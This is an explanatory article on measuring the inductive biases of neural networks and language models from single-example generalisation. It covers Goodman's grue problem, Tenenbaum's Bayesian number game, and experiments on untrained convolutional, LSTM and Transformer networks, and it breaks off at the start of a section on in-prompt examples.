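# Measuring the concepts and inductive biases of language models from how they generalise one example

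## What one example can show about a learner

In machine learning, an inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another when both fit the data. *What They Do When in Doubt* (Kharitonov and Chaabouni, 2020) introduces the idea by asking what f(4) is if f(3) = 6. The answer is 6 if f is constant, 7 if f adds three, 8 if f doubles, and 24 if f is the factorial (3 × 2 × 1 = 6). Any other number is also possible, because some function gives 6 for 3 and that number for 4. All these answers fit the example equally well, so a learner that regularly gives 8 is drawing on something it had before it saw the question.

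In a one-example probe, the experimenter gives a learner one example and records its responses to many new cases. Together, these responses are the learner's generalisation pattern. For the probe to work, at least two candidate rules have to agree on the example and disagree on some of the new cases. Kharitonov and Chaabouni take the logic from Noam Chomsky's poverty of the stimulus argument about how children acquire grammar. If a learner makes a generalisation that nothing in the training data favours, the generalisation comes from the learner. In this kind of work, words such as "prefer" and "accept" describe only a learner's outputs, not what goes on inside it.

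We need to test the learner on many new cases because one answer is almost as ambiguous as one example. A learner that gives 8 for f(4) may be doubling, but the function x² − 5x + 12 also gives 6 for 3 and 8 for 4. It differs from doubling at every other input, giving 12 instead of 10 for 5, for instance.

Learners that hardly generalise are usually said to memorise, a word that covers two opposite behaviours, both of which reproduce the training data perfectly. A network may store only the answer and give it for every input, for instance by always answering 6. A learner may instead store the example itself, so that after being told that 16 belongs to a set, it accepts no other number.

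### Grue and gavagai

The problem is older than machine learning. Its best-known form is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's emerald example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains in detail. Suppose that every emerald examined before some time t is green. Call a thing "grue" if it is first examined before t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined before t is then both green and grue, so these observations support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". But the grue hypothesis predicts that an emerald first examined after t will be blue rather than green.

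Goodman argued that we cannot reject grue just because its definition mentions a time, since which predicates need a time in their definitions depends on the language we start from. Suppose "bleen" means blue if examined before t, and otherwise green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would need a time to define "green", as grue before t and bleen afterwards. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so no test of form or meaning can show which predicates are suitable for induction. Goodman instead looked at how people have used the predicates. When two hypotheses have the same record of success, he favoured the one whose predicate is better entrenched, and people have extended "green" to new cases many times and "grue" hardly ever. The text used to train a language model contains many of those past extensions, so on Goodman's view we would expect the model to favour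 green. A randomly initialised network has no such history, so its choices must have some other source.

W. V. Quine applied the puzzle to word meaning in 1960. A linguist studying an unknown language sees a rabbit run past and hears a speaker say "gavagai". "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but "undetached rabbit part" and "brief stage in the life of a rabbit" also fit the scene. Pointing again does not help, since whoever points at a rabbit also points at its parts and stages. In practice, listeners usually take the word to mean the whole animal, and an account of learning has to explain why they prefer that meaning.

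### What a language model brings to the example

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (billions in a large model) that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a program repeatedly adjusts them on an enormous body of text to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a pretrained model's weights, for instance so that it answers questions instead of continuing them.

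An experimenter can give a language model an example by fine-tuning on it or by putting it in the prompt, the text the model receives before it responds. Fine-tuning, which often involves many passes over the same sentence, changes the model's weights and so affects everything it does afterwards. An example in the prompt leaves the weights unchanged and affects only the response to that prompt. Any use the model makes of it is called in-context learning.

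Giving a model one example in a prompt and fine-tuning it on that example may produce different generalisation patterns. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that two models with different weights can assign the same probabilities to every text yet respond differently to fine-tuning on the same data. Fine-tuning on one example might therefore reveal a difference between two such models that no prompt could.

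What a probe measures also depends on the learner's history. A network with random weights has no sensible answer to f(4) until someone trains it on f(3) = 6. Its answer then reflects its architecture (how the network is wired), how its starting weights were drawn and the training procedure, but no prior knowledge of arithmetic or English. A checkpoint also reflects all the text the model has trained on so far, and a series of checkpoints lets a researcher see when a preference appeared. The finished model has usually been fine-tuned as well. If fine-tuning made it answer "no" in unclear cases, it will seem to have a very narrow concept, even though the pattern reflects a general habit of answering "no" rather than anything about numbers or rabbits. A researcher cannot tell from the finished model's answers alone which stage produced them.

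In a small experiment, Reizinger and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions of a Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. They trained the networks on many strings, so this was not a one-example test. Each string had some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb or aaabbb. These strings follow two rules: they contain equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a comes after a b. The researchers then gave the networks prompts that already broke the ordering rule, such as abaa, to see whether they would still make the numbers of a's and b's equal. Training on correct strings does not reward either choice, because a prompt like abaa has probability zero under the training distribution. The trained networks made the numbers equal in 43.7 per cent of cases, averaged over 20 runs from different random starts, while untrained networks never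 did.

The experimenters also trained two more versions with added helpful or harmful data. All three versions predicted ordinary test strings with the same minimal error, but they differed widely on the odd prompts. Equal skill at predicting text is therefore not evidence of equal bias, and a researcher who wants to know how a particular model extends an example has to test that model.

### Averaging over hypotheses

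The most widely used mathematical account of generalisation from one example comes from psychology. In *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, Shepard (1987) studied how people and animals carry a response over from one stimulus to another. He placed stimuli in a "psychological space", where distance represents how different two stimuli are to the learner, and found that the probability of generalising from one to the other falls roughly exponentially with that distance. As Shepard and Kannappan (1990) summarise the explanation in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, the learner assumes that the stimulus lies in a "consequential region" of stimuli that share the consequence just met, but does not know the region's location, size or shape.

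If the space is a line, and every position is equally likely for an interval of length s that contains the example, the chance that the interval also covers a point at distance d from the example is 1 − d/s when s is larger than d, and zero otherwise. The learner does not know s, so it averages this chance over all lengths, and the result falls as d grows. If, after seeing the example, its beliefs about the length follow the density (s/σ²)e^(−s/σ), where σ sets the typical length, the average is exactly the exponential curve e^(−d/σ).

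In 1999 Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, applied this way of thinking to sets that need not be regions of any space. A hypothesis h is now any candidate set, such as the even numbers. Before the example arrives, the learner gives each hypothesis a probability p(h), its prior. After the example x, Bayes' rule yields an updated probability, the posterior:

p(h | x) = p(x | h) p(h) / Σ p(x | h′) p(h′)

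The sum below the line runs over all hypotheses and only makes the posteriors add up to one. What matters is the product above it, prior times likelihood, where the likelihood p(x | h) is the probability of meeting x if h is the true set. To decide about a new case y the learner does not have to pick a winner. It adds up the posteriors of all the hypotheses that contain y:

P(y belongs | x) = Σ p(h | x), over every h that contains y

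For the likelihood, Tenenbaum assumed that someone draws the example at random from the true set. If the set h has |h| members, then p(x | h) = 1/|h| when x is in h and 0 when it is not. An example therefore counts more for a small set that contains it than for a large one, because a random draw from the large set is more likely to give something else. This is called the size principle. With n independent examples, all in h, the likelihood becomes 1/|h|ⁿ, so the advantage of small sets grows exponentially with n.

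The learner need not assume strong sampling, in which the example is drawn at random from the set. Under weak sampling, the learner comes across 16 by accident and only then finds out that it qualifies. The likelihood is then 1 for every set that contains 16, so the example rules out the sets without 16 and leaves the relative weights of the rest unchanged. Experiments are needed to find out which assumption describes a language model that is given an example in a prompt. The evidence is incomplete even for people. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson, 2017) calls the case for giving the size principle law-like status "far from conclusive".

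### The number game, worked for 16

Tenenbaum used a guessing game in which a computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100 according to a simple concept. The player sees one or more accepted numbers and judges which others the program would accept. Suppose the example is 16 and the learner considers only six hypotheses, each with a prior of one sixth.

| Hypothesis | Members | Likelihood of 16 | Posterior | Posterior without "16 alone" | Contains 64? | Contains 17? |
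|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.047 | yes | no |
| Multiples of 4 | 25 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.094 | yes | no |
| Squares | 10 | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.234 | yes | no |
| Powers of two, from 2 | 6 | 0.167 | 0.117 | 0.391 | yes | no |
| 11 to 20 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.234 | no | yes |
| 16 alone | 1 | 1.000 | 0.701 | – | no | no |

The six likelihoods add up to about 1.427. Since the priors are equal, they cancel, and each posterior is the likelihood divided by that total. Four hypotheses contain 64, and their likelihoods sum to 0.327, so the chance of accepting 64 is 0.327/1.427, or about 0.23. Only the interval contains 17, so the chance of accepting 17 is 0.100/1.427, or about 0.07. Most of the probability goes to "16 alone", the hypothesis under which the learner accepts nothing new. Without that hypothesis, the total drops to 0.427, and the chances rise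 to about 0.77 for 64 and 0.23 for 17. The ratio between them is still a little over three to one. A low overall rate of acceptance and a preference for 64 over 17 are therefore separate facts about a learner, and the results of a probe ought to include both.

Tenenbaum played the game with eight people, who rated how probable it was that each of 30 test numbers belonged with the example. The single-example trials came first so that sets of several numbers could not influence the ratings. After 16, most ratings were fairly similar, but 8 scored higher than 9 or 6, and 17 higher than 87. The short list above gives the same order, with 0.16 for 8, 0.07 for 9 and 0.01 for 6, then 0.07 for 17 and zero for 87. The zero occurs only because the list is short. Tenenbaum's own model had 5,083 hypotheses, made up of mathematical properties and every interval between 1 and 100. He divided half of the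 prior equally among the mathematical properties and the other half among the intervals, favouring those of middling length over very short and very long ones.

The ratings changed when people saw four examples instead of one. People who saw 16, 8, 2 and 64 accepted the powers of two and rejected nearly everything else. Those who saw 16, 23, 19 and 20 accepted numbers close to the examples, and their ratings fell off beyond a distance of two or three. A single model with one prior predicted the ratings in all these cases with an R² of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect fit). In this account, one mechanism can produce both rule-following and similarity judgments. The answers appear to follow a rule when one hypothesis has nearly all the posterior probability, and they fall off gradually when many overlapping hypotheses share it.

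The averaging matters as much as the size principle. After a single example, a learner that picks only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood will choose the smallest set on its list that contains the example. If "16 alone" is on the list, it will memorise the example. Tenenbaum found such a model too conservative to match people on single-example trials, but *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) reports much the same behaviour from o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model.

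The prior plays the role that Goodman assigned to entrenchment. The concept "powers of two, except 4 and 32" contains 16 and has four members, so its likelihood is 0.25, against 0.167 for all the powers of two, and the size principle favours it. People ignore it all the same, and a Bayesian model can reproduce that only by giving it a very low prior. The formula doesn't explain where that low prior comes from.

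### What a single example leaves undecided

An experimenter can work backwards from acceptance rates to posteriors. If the six hypotheses are the whole list, five well-chosen test numbers are enough to recover all six posteriors. Only the even numbers contain 6, so the acceptance rate for 6 is their posterior. The rate for 28 is that posterior plus the posterior of the multiples of 4. The rate for 36 exceeds the rate for 28 by the posterior of the squares, and the rate for 32 exceeds it by that of the powers of two. Only the interval contains 17, so the rate for 17 is the interval's posterior. Subtracting these five posteriors from 1 gives the posterior of "16 alone". Testing only 64 and 17 would not separate the even numbers, the multiples of 4, the squares and the powers of two, because all four contain 64.

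The weak point is the assumed list of hypotheses, which the experimenter drew up. If the hypotheses are unrestricted, some posterior fits any pattern of generalisation. Given any acceptance rates that assign 1 to the example, we can form, for each threshold between 0 and 1, the set of all numbers whose rate is at least that threshold. If the threshold is chosen uniformly at random, the probability that a number falls in the set equals its rate. Generalisation from one example therefore can't refute the Bayesian account itself. It can only count against a particular list of hypotheses fixed beforehand. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) makes the list depend less on the experimenter by having a language model propose hypotheses in plain English, which are then reweighted by a likelihood and a prior estimated from human judgements.

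Even a correct list leaves a further ambiguity, and this one has a short proof. Let learner A follow the size principle with a prior p(h). After an example x, its posterior for each hypothesis that contains x is proportional to

p(h) × 1/|h|

Let learner B ignore size, with a likelihood of 1 for every set that contains x, and give it a different prior, q(h), proportional to p(h)/|h|. Its posterior is proportional to

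q(h) × 1, which is proportional to p(h)/|h|

The two posteriors are the same, so they give the same predictions. This holds for any example x. Repeating the probe with 16, 60 and 81, using a fresh learner each time, therefore cannot show whether the learner discounts large sets when it sees evidence or started out with less belief in them, because a one-example probe measures only the product of prior and likelihood. The same ambiguity arises on a continuous scale with Shepard's curve, e^(−d/σ). A learner that applies the size principle produces this curve if its prior density over interval lengths s is (s/σ²)e^(−s/σ). A learner that ignores size produces the same curve if its prior is (1/σ)e^(−s/σ), which is the first prior divided by s and rescaled.

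A second example can distinguish A from B. In the six-hypothesis game, A starts with equal priors, while B's priors are the posteriors from the table, which range from 0.70 for "16 alone" down to 0.014 for the even numbers. After seeing 16, both accept 12 with probability 0.11. Suppose the second example is 8, which rules out the squares, the interval and "16 alone". A again divides each remaining hypothesis's probability by its size, which puts almost all of its posterior on the powers of two, so it accepts 12 with a probability of about 0.07. B only removes the three hypotheses that 8 rules out, and its probability of accepting 12 rises to about 0.26.

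Asking about 64 before giving any example would also tell A and B apart, if the learner can answer, since A would start at 0.67 and B at 0.23. Researchers can also use a learner's answers as its next examples, which can reveal its prior over many rounds.

Tenenbaum's data show the tie in practice. A version of his model without the size principle matched people's answers well on trials with one number but failed on trials with four, where people's answers became more specific and the model's did not. He also tested it on a word-learning task in which people looked at photographs of objects, heard a made-up word such as "blicket" for one or three of them, and picked the other blickets from 24 test objects. Again, the version without the size principle accounted only for the single-example trials. *Word learning as Bayesian inference* (Tenenbaum and Xu, 2000) developed the theory for words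 of this sort. It offers one answer to the problem facing Quine's linguist, which is that the listener starts with a short list of likely meanings and a few more examples narrow it quickly.

Repeating an example can change what a learner infers from it. If 16 appears twice and learner A treats the appearances as independent draws, its probability for 64 falls from 0.23 to 0.04, because drawing the same number twice from a large set is unlikely. Learner B's probability stays at 0.23. Fine-tuning a language model on one sentence for a hundred steps presents one distinct example a hundred times, and nobody can say in advance whether the effect on the weights resembles one draw, a hundred draws or neither. An account of an experiment therefore has to report how many distinct examples the learner received and how often it saw them.

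### What the word "concept" adds

Suppose a model is told that 16 qualifies, then accepts 2, 4, 8, 32 and 64 and rejects every other number on the test. Saying that the model groups these numbers under the concept "power of two" goes further than listing them, because it also predicts the results of tests that nobody has run yet. The model should accept the same numbers if it is given 32 instead of 16. If the test is extended to larger numbers, it should also accept 128 and 256. The grouping should carry over to other properties, so if the model is told that a certain machine jams on 16, it should rate a jam on 8 as more likely than a jam on 17. Its answers should also be the same whether the prompt contains "16" or "sixteen".

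If those predictions hold, the word "concept" is justified, because it summarises many results and predicts others. If an example of 32 also leads the model to accept 31 and 33, the list accurately recorded how the model generalised around 16, but calling that a concept was a mistake. A model may also have seen the number game in its training text and be repeating answers from there, in which case it could do well on the familiar version and fail the variants. Using the word "concept" this way doesn't require a symbol for "power of two" in the weights. Tenenbaum offered his theory as a description of what people compute, and left open that the brain might do it with separate processes for rules and for similarity.

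Goodman's difficulty remains because no finite series of tests can exclude every rival hypothesis. A model could, for example, treat the powers of two alike up to a million and split them in some odd way beyond it. But tests on new examples, properties and wordings can exclude the hypotheses we have reason to take seriously, such as that the model generalises by nearness to 16, by a shared last digit or from a stock phrase in the training text.

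## Untrained networks fitted to a single example

Networks that start from random weights most clearly show the inductive biases of an architecture and its training procedure. In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) trained image networks to reproduce a single 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image of a handwritten 7. Each network saw this image two million times, once per training step. Two simple rules fit the example perfectly. The identity function returns its input, and the constant function returns the 7 for any input. To see which rule a network had learned, the researchers tested it on other digits, pictures of clothing, geometric patterns and random pixels.

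The researchers also showed, by writing down suitable weights, that each type of network they used can copy every image. A network that fails to copy new images could therefore copy them with different weights.

The outcome for convolutional networks depended on their depth. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, applying the same weights everywhere, so each output pixel depends only on a small patch of the input. Networks of up to five layers copied new images fairly accurately, apart from flaws at the edges. Deeper ones began to produce outlines of the input, like an edge detector, and a 20-layer network produced the 7 for every input. All of them reproduced the training image, so these differences did not show in their training error.

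Producing the same 7 for every input is hard for a convolutional network, because its filters work identically at every position and cannot directly tell the centre from a corner. Zhang and colleagues examined the intermediate layers and found that the deep network seemed to use the padding around the image to locate positions, building the digit inwards from the borders over its last several layers. Memorisation, meaning here that the network gives the trained answer for every input, was therefore not a sign that it had learned little.

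Fully connected networks, in which every output pixel can depend on every input pixel, never copied new images well after training on a single digit, a 7. Deep networks returned the 7 for every input. One-layer networks returned near white noise for images unlike the 7, which Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 1 explains.

### Why one layer gives noise

A one-layer network of this kind multiplies the image by a table of weights: f(x) = Wx, where x is the list of pixel values. Write x̂ for the training image, W⁰ for the random starting weights and I for the table that copies its input exactly. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For this task, that direction comes from the gradient

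(W − I) x̂x̂ᵀ

Every update is therefore a column vector multiplied by x̂ᵀ. If an image is perpendicular to x̂, the pixel-by-pixel products of the two images add up to zero. That sum is x̂ᵀ times the image, so the update has no effect on it. Training changes only how the network handles the part of an input that lies in the direction of the training image.

Any test image x splits into a parallel part, which is a multiple of x̂, and a perpendicular part:

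x = x∥ + x⊥, with x∥ = (x̂ᵀx / ‖x̂‖²) x̂

Since the trained network copies x̂, it also copies every multiple of x̂. It still treats the perpendicular part as it did before training, so its output is

f(x) = x∥ + W⁰x⊥

We can check this with an image of two pixels. Let x̂ = (2, 0), and let the starting weights have the rows (0.3, −0.5) and (0.2, 0.4). Training changes the first column from (0.3, 0.2) to (1, 0), so that the network copies x̂, and leaves the second column, (−0.5, 0.4), unchanged. The test image (1, 1) has a parallel part (1, 0) and a perpendicular part (0, 1). The network copies the first and turns the second into (−0.5, 0.4), so it outputs (0.5, 0.4) instead of (1, 1). An image of 784 pixels has 784 independent directions, and one example determines the network's response in only one of them.

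The noise comes from the random starting weights. *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues, 2019) analyses the same kind of network with all its weights starting at zero. The noise term then disappears, and the output is always a multiple of the training image, which in the two-pixel case is (1, 0). If the weights start at I, the network already copies every input, so the gradient is zero and the output is the correct (1, 1). With the same architecture, example and update rule, the starting weights alone determine whether the network produces noise, a scaled copy of the training image or a perfect copy of its input.

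Adding layers can change what a network learns even when it doesn't change which functions the network can compute. A stack of linear layers, none of them narrower than the image, can compute exactly the same functions as a single linear layer, because multiplying several tables of weights together gives another table. Zhang and colleagues found that deeper linear stacks nevertheless had a strong bias towards returning the trained digit. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, the two networks have the same hypotheses but behave as if they had different priors. Gradient descent follows a different path when it adjusts several tables that are multiplied together than when it adjusts a single table.

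### How many examples are in one image

A single picture gives a convolutional filter many training examples, which makes the success of the shallow convolutional networks less surprising than it looks in light of Theorem 1. A network with one layer, one grey channel and a 5 by 5 filter has only 25 weights. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels contains 784 patches, and each is a small training example in which the filter has to return the centre pixel.

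Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 2 bounds the error of a one-layer convolutional network on new images. For this network, the bound is proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to 25 × (25 − r), where r is the number of linearly independent patches in the training image. Once r reaches 25, the only filter that fits the example is the one that copies its input. The architecture rules out always drawing a 7, because a single small filter cannot draw a 7 that isn't in the input, so the generalisation comes entirely from this restriction. It also depends on the training image. Blank padding around the digit adds pixels but no independent patches, so it doesn't change the bound.

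Depth makes it possible for a convolutional network to learn the constant function. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that a linear convolutional network needs a minimum depth to memorise arbitrary images, because every output pixel must be able to depend on every input pixel. A 5 by 5 filter carries information at most two pixels further with each layer, so crossing a 28-pixel image takes 14 layers. Zhang and colleagues' networks began to turn towards the constant function at about 15 layers, but this agreement is only suggestive because the proof covers linear networks and theirs were non-linear. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also trained a U-Net, a deep convolutional network that shrinks an image and enlarges it again, on one colour photograph. It returned that photograph when they gave it white squares, random noise or new pictures.

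### Counting, adding and multiplying

Kharitonov and Chaabouni moved the experiment from images to strings, so that a network could be trained on a version of the f(3) = 6 puzzle. In their first task, the only training example mapped a string of l a's to a string of l b's. They tested the network on strings up to ten symbols shorter or longer. A network that counts outputs as many b's as there are a's, while one that memorises always outputs l b's.

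In the second task, the training example paired l a's with 2l b's, and the test strings were up to three symbols shorter or longer. A network could fit this example by doubling the input length, adding l to it or memorising the output. If the example pairs 20 a's with 40 b's, then for 23 a's a network that doubles gives 46 b's, one that adds gives 43 and one that memorises gives 40.

The researchers compared several architectures, each with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. An LSTM reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. Without attention, its decoder works from a summary of the whole input, and with attention it can also use individual positions in the input. A Transformer uses attention throughout. They showed each network its one pair 3,000 times and repeated every experiment with 100 random seeds, which set the starting weights and other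 random choices in training.

Their simpler measure is the fraction of perfect agreement, the share of runs in which the network follows a rule on every test string. The table lists every rule that the network followed perfectly in at least 1% of runs.

| Training pair | LSTM without attention | LSTM with attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a's → 10 b's | none | memorise 0.20 | memorise, at least 0.97 |
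| 20 a's → 20 b's | count 0.07 | count 0.70, memorise 0.16 | memorise, at least 0.97 |
| 30 a's → 30 b's | count 0.97 | count 0.96, memorise 0.02 | memorise, at least 0.97 |
| 40 a's → 40 b's | count 1.00 | count 0.99 | memorise, at least 0.97 |
| 5 a's → 10 b's | add 0.04 | memorise 0.97 | memorise 1.00 |
| 10 a's → 20 b's | add 0.95, double 0.01 | add 0.40, double 0.28, memorise 0.18 | memorise 1.00 |
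| 15 a's → 30 b's | double 0.65, add 0.07 | double 0.83, add 0.15 | memorise 1.00 |
| 20 a's → 40 b's | double 0.94 | double 0.98 | memorise 1.00 |

Convolutional sequence networks behaved like the Transformers, memorising in more than 90 per cent of runs on the first task and in all runs on the second. On the first task, the LSTMs without attention counted in every run when the example had 40 symbols and in none when it had 10. On the second task, they mostly added at length 10 and mostly doubled at length 20.

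### Description length as a measure of bias

Perfect agreement says little when few runs follow any rule perfectly, as happened with the LSTMs without attention at length 10. Kharitonov and Chaabouni therefore added a finer measure, description length. Imagine that a sender wants to transmit the answers that a candidate rule gives for the new inputs. The receiver already has the inputs and an identical copy of the learner, trained on the same first example. If the learner gives the next answer a probability of p, sending it costs −ln p units, known as nats. An answer the learner is certain of costs nothing, and one it gives a probability of one half costs 0.69. After each answer, sender and receiver both retrain the learner from its original starting weights, with the new pair included. The description length of the rule is the total cost:

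L = −Σ ln p(next answer | its input, all earlier pairs)

Suppose there are three new inputs, and the learner gives the counting answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 as they arrive. The description length for counting is then 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.05 = 0.97 nats, allowing for rounding. If the same procedure with the memorising answers gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the description length for memorising is 1.61 + 0.69 + 0.11 = 2.41 nats. Counting has the shorter description, so by this measure the learner is biased towards counting. Since adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, the gap of 1.44 nats means that the learner gave the counting answers about 4.2 times as much probability overall (0.38 against 0.09).

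For LSTMs without attention at length 10, the average was 88.27 nats for counting and 48.67 for memorising, so they leaned towards memorising even though no run memorised perfectly. At length 20, the averages were 2.49 nats for counting and 55.67 for memorising. Only 7 per cent of runs counted perfectly, so most of the others must have come close.

Description length is more sensitive than the fraction of perfect agreement, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a single example. After the first answer, the learner trains on two examples, then three, and each new one follows the rule under test. A short description can therefore mean either that the learner already favoured the rule after one example or that it learned the rule quickly from a few more. The fraction of perfect agreement doesn't have this ambiguity, so both measures are worth reporting.

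### Whose bias is it?

The same LSTM network adds or doubles depending on the length of its example, so the table doesn't simply show that LSTMs count and Transformers memorise. Kharitonov and Chaabouni found a similar shift when they mapped l a's to 3l b's. For an input of m a's, LSTMs without attention most often gave 2l + m b's after an example of length 5 (0.49 of runs), l + 2m after one of length 10 (0.92) and 3m after one of length 20 (0.78). The constant added is 10 in the first two cases and zero in the last. The researchers suggest that these networks multiply instead of adding very large numbers.

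Changing the network or its training can also change the result. With an example of 40 symbols, LSTMs without attention counted in every run when they had one layer. With ten layers, they counted in 6 per cent of runs and memorised in 47 per cent. Dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, mattered as much. The main experiments used a dropout rate of one half. Without dropout, none of these LSTMs counted perfectly, and memorising had a shorter description length than counting (16.52 nats against 56.23).

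Many preferences did survive, with only three outright reversals across 136 combinations of network size and task. Transformers kept memorising on both of these tasks whatever their size or dropout rate. The effect of the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, was harder to test. When Kharitonov and Chaabouni replaced Adam, their usual optimiser, with plain stochastic gradient descent, most networks failed to learn even the training pair. The Transformers and convolutional networks that did learn it memorised as before.

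In Zhang and colleagues' image experiments, networks trained with different optimisers all fitted the 7 but treated new images very differently. The scale of the random starting weights also affected the results, and one common scheme for setting them left heavy artefacts in the copies. A two-layer fully connected network tended towards speckled noise on new images when the researchers trained only its first layer, and towards the 7 when they trained both. Adding shortcuts that carry the input past some layers pushed fully connected networks strongly towards copying their input.

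Repeated runs gave very similar results. Convolutional networks trained on a 3 or a 0 also went through the same sequence as depth increased, from copying the input to producing outlines to always outputting the training digit. When trained on 60,000 digits, however, the deepest convolutional networks copied new images. Fully connected networks trained on the same 60,000 digits copied digits but still failed on other kinds of picture.

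A one-example result therefore depends on the architecture, size, starting weights, optimiser, dropout and example together. A preference is a property of the architecture only to the extent that it persists when the other factors change. By that standard, memorising on these two tasks is fairly stable in small Transformers trained from scratch, while doubling depends on combining a one-layer LSTM with long examples and plenty of dropout.

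### What untrained Transformers favour

Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, measured the biases of Transformers before any training. They fed 10,000 random token sequences to networks with random weights and recorded which token each network rated most likely to come next. The vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens, so if the top predictions were spread evenly, each token would be predicted for 0.002 per cent of sequences. In a GPT-2-style network with 1.2 billion weights, one token was the top prediction for 10.2 per cent of the longest sequences. With a different seed, another token was the most common top prediction, at 6.35 per cent. The effect was far weaker in a small network built like Meta's LLaMA-2, where no token exceeded 0.09 per cent, so the size of the effect varies with the network's design.

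Li and colleagues trace the favouritism to the activation functions, which make a network non-linear. Many of these treat positive and negative inputs differently, which pushes the internal representations of unrelated inputs in a common direction, and attention then strengthens the effect. This may help to explain why some networks give one answer to everything. If different inputs already have similar representations near the output, fitting an answer to one of them will tend to fit it to the others. This is a conjecture about Kharitonov and Chaabouni's results, and their Transformers had only one layer. Li and colleagues also report that these seed-specific preferences persist through training, so a researcher who tests only one seed can mistake a preference that comes from the starting weights for a bias of the architecture.

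In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) studied which yes-or-no functions of a string of bits a Transformer with random weights computes. A function's sensitivity at a string is the number of bits in the string that would each change the answer if flipped alone. For parity, which asks whether the number of ones is even, every flip changes the answer, so every string has the maximum sensitivity. For majority, which asks whether ones outnumber zeros, most strings have a sensitivity of zero because one flip can change the answer only when the counts are nearly tied. The researchers proved that, for long enough strings, a Transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function with many low-sensitivity strings. Weights that compute parity exist, but they take up no volume in the space of all weights,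 so random initialization will almost surely miss them.

In their experiments, the bias towards insensitive functions persisted after training, although Transformers reliably learned majority. A constant function is the least sensitive kind, so the memorising Transformers, which give a constant answer, are consistent with this bias. However, the theorem doesn't predict their behaviour, because it concerns flipping bits in very long strings, whereas the counting task changes the length of a short string.

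Even among Transformers, inductive biases vary. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced only the architecture's fixed non-linear functions with ones tuned to a particular task. They then froze these functions and trained new networks from scratch, on many examples rather than one. On four-digit addition, the tuned networks learned two to three times faster. Most of the benefits disappeared on other tasks, where many of the tuned designs did worse than the standard one. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) likewise attributes neural networks' preference for simple functions largely to the choice of activation function.

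Teney and colleagues also found that a standard Transformer trained to copy strings of 2 to 10 symbols failed completely on longer ones. Changing how the network represents positions helped, and tuning the curves helped further, but neither solved the problem. The Transformer struggled with unfamiliar lengths even after training on plenty of examples, which suggests that an untrained one fitted to a single example is unlikely to generalise to new lengths.

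Kharitonov and Chaabouni's own results support this. In another task, they trained each network on four examples. Each input had a single symbol between two blocks of four identical symbols, and the answer was the symbol in the middle. Both "give the middle symbol" and "give the fifth symbol" fit these examples. When the blocks became shorter or longer, 69 per cent of the Transformers chose the middle symbol every time, and all of them did once the researchers enlarged the vectors that represent the symbols. The convolutional networks always gave the fifth. Transformers had memorised their single example when the rule concerned length, but here they had four examples and generalised by structure.

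### Why memorising from scratch says little about a pretrained model

Kharitonov and Chaabouni also tested a Transformer variant close to the design of current language models, and it memorised in all 20 runs of both the counting and the doubling task. We should not expect a pretrained language model to do the same and answer every string of a's with a fixed number of b's, whatever the string's length. The networks in their experiments had never seen the symbols before, and the input and output alphabets shared no symbols. A pretrained model has already seen many instances of counting, copying and lists of paired items before it is given the example.

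Pretraining gives a network different starting weights, and Theorem 1 shows how much those can matter. In the two-pixel network, the starting weights W⁰ alone determined the response to any input perpendicular to the example. The network produced noise for those inputs when W⁰ was random, and copied them when W⁰ already did so. A language model is far more complicated than one table of weights, but training it on a single example also starts from what its weights already do.

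In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) review the evidence and conclude that pretrained networks can have entirely different inductive biases from networks trained from scratch. They attribute much of this difference to meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small learning problems and so becomes better at solving new ones from a few examples. Predicting text can have a similar effect, because a passage often sets up a pattern and then continues it.

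Pretraining can help even when the data has no meaning. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers first on formal languages, which are sets of artificial strings that follow strict rules, and then on ordinary text. A model with a billion weights reached the same prediction error as one trained only on ordinary text while using 33 per cent fewer tokens, and it generalised better on tests of grammar. Attention heads, the units that control which earlier tokens the model uses, formed during the formal-language stage and remained crucial for the model's grammar afterwards. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes pretraining in general as a "soft" inductive bias for later fine-tuning. Pretraining makes some generalisations easier to reach without ruling out the others, whereas a small convolutional filter rules out the constant 7.

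The comparison with these experiments is even weaker when the example comes in a prompt, because a model that counts after one example must be using something it learned in earlier training.

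## One example in the prompt: numbers, rules and features

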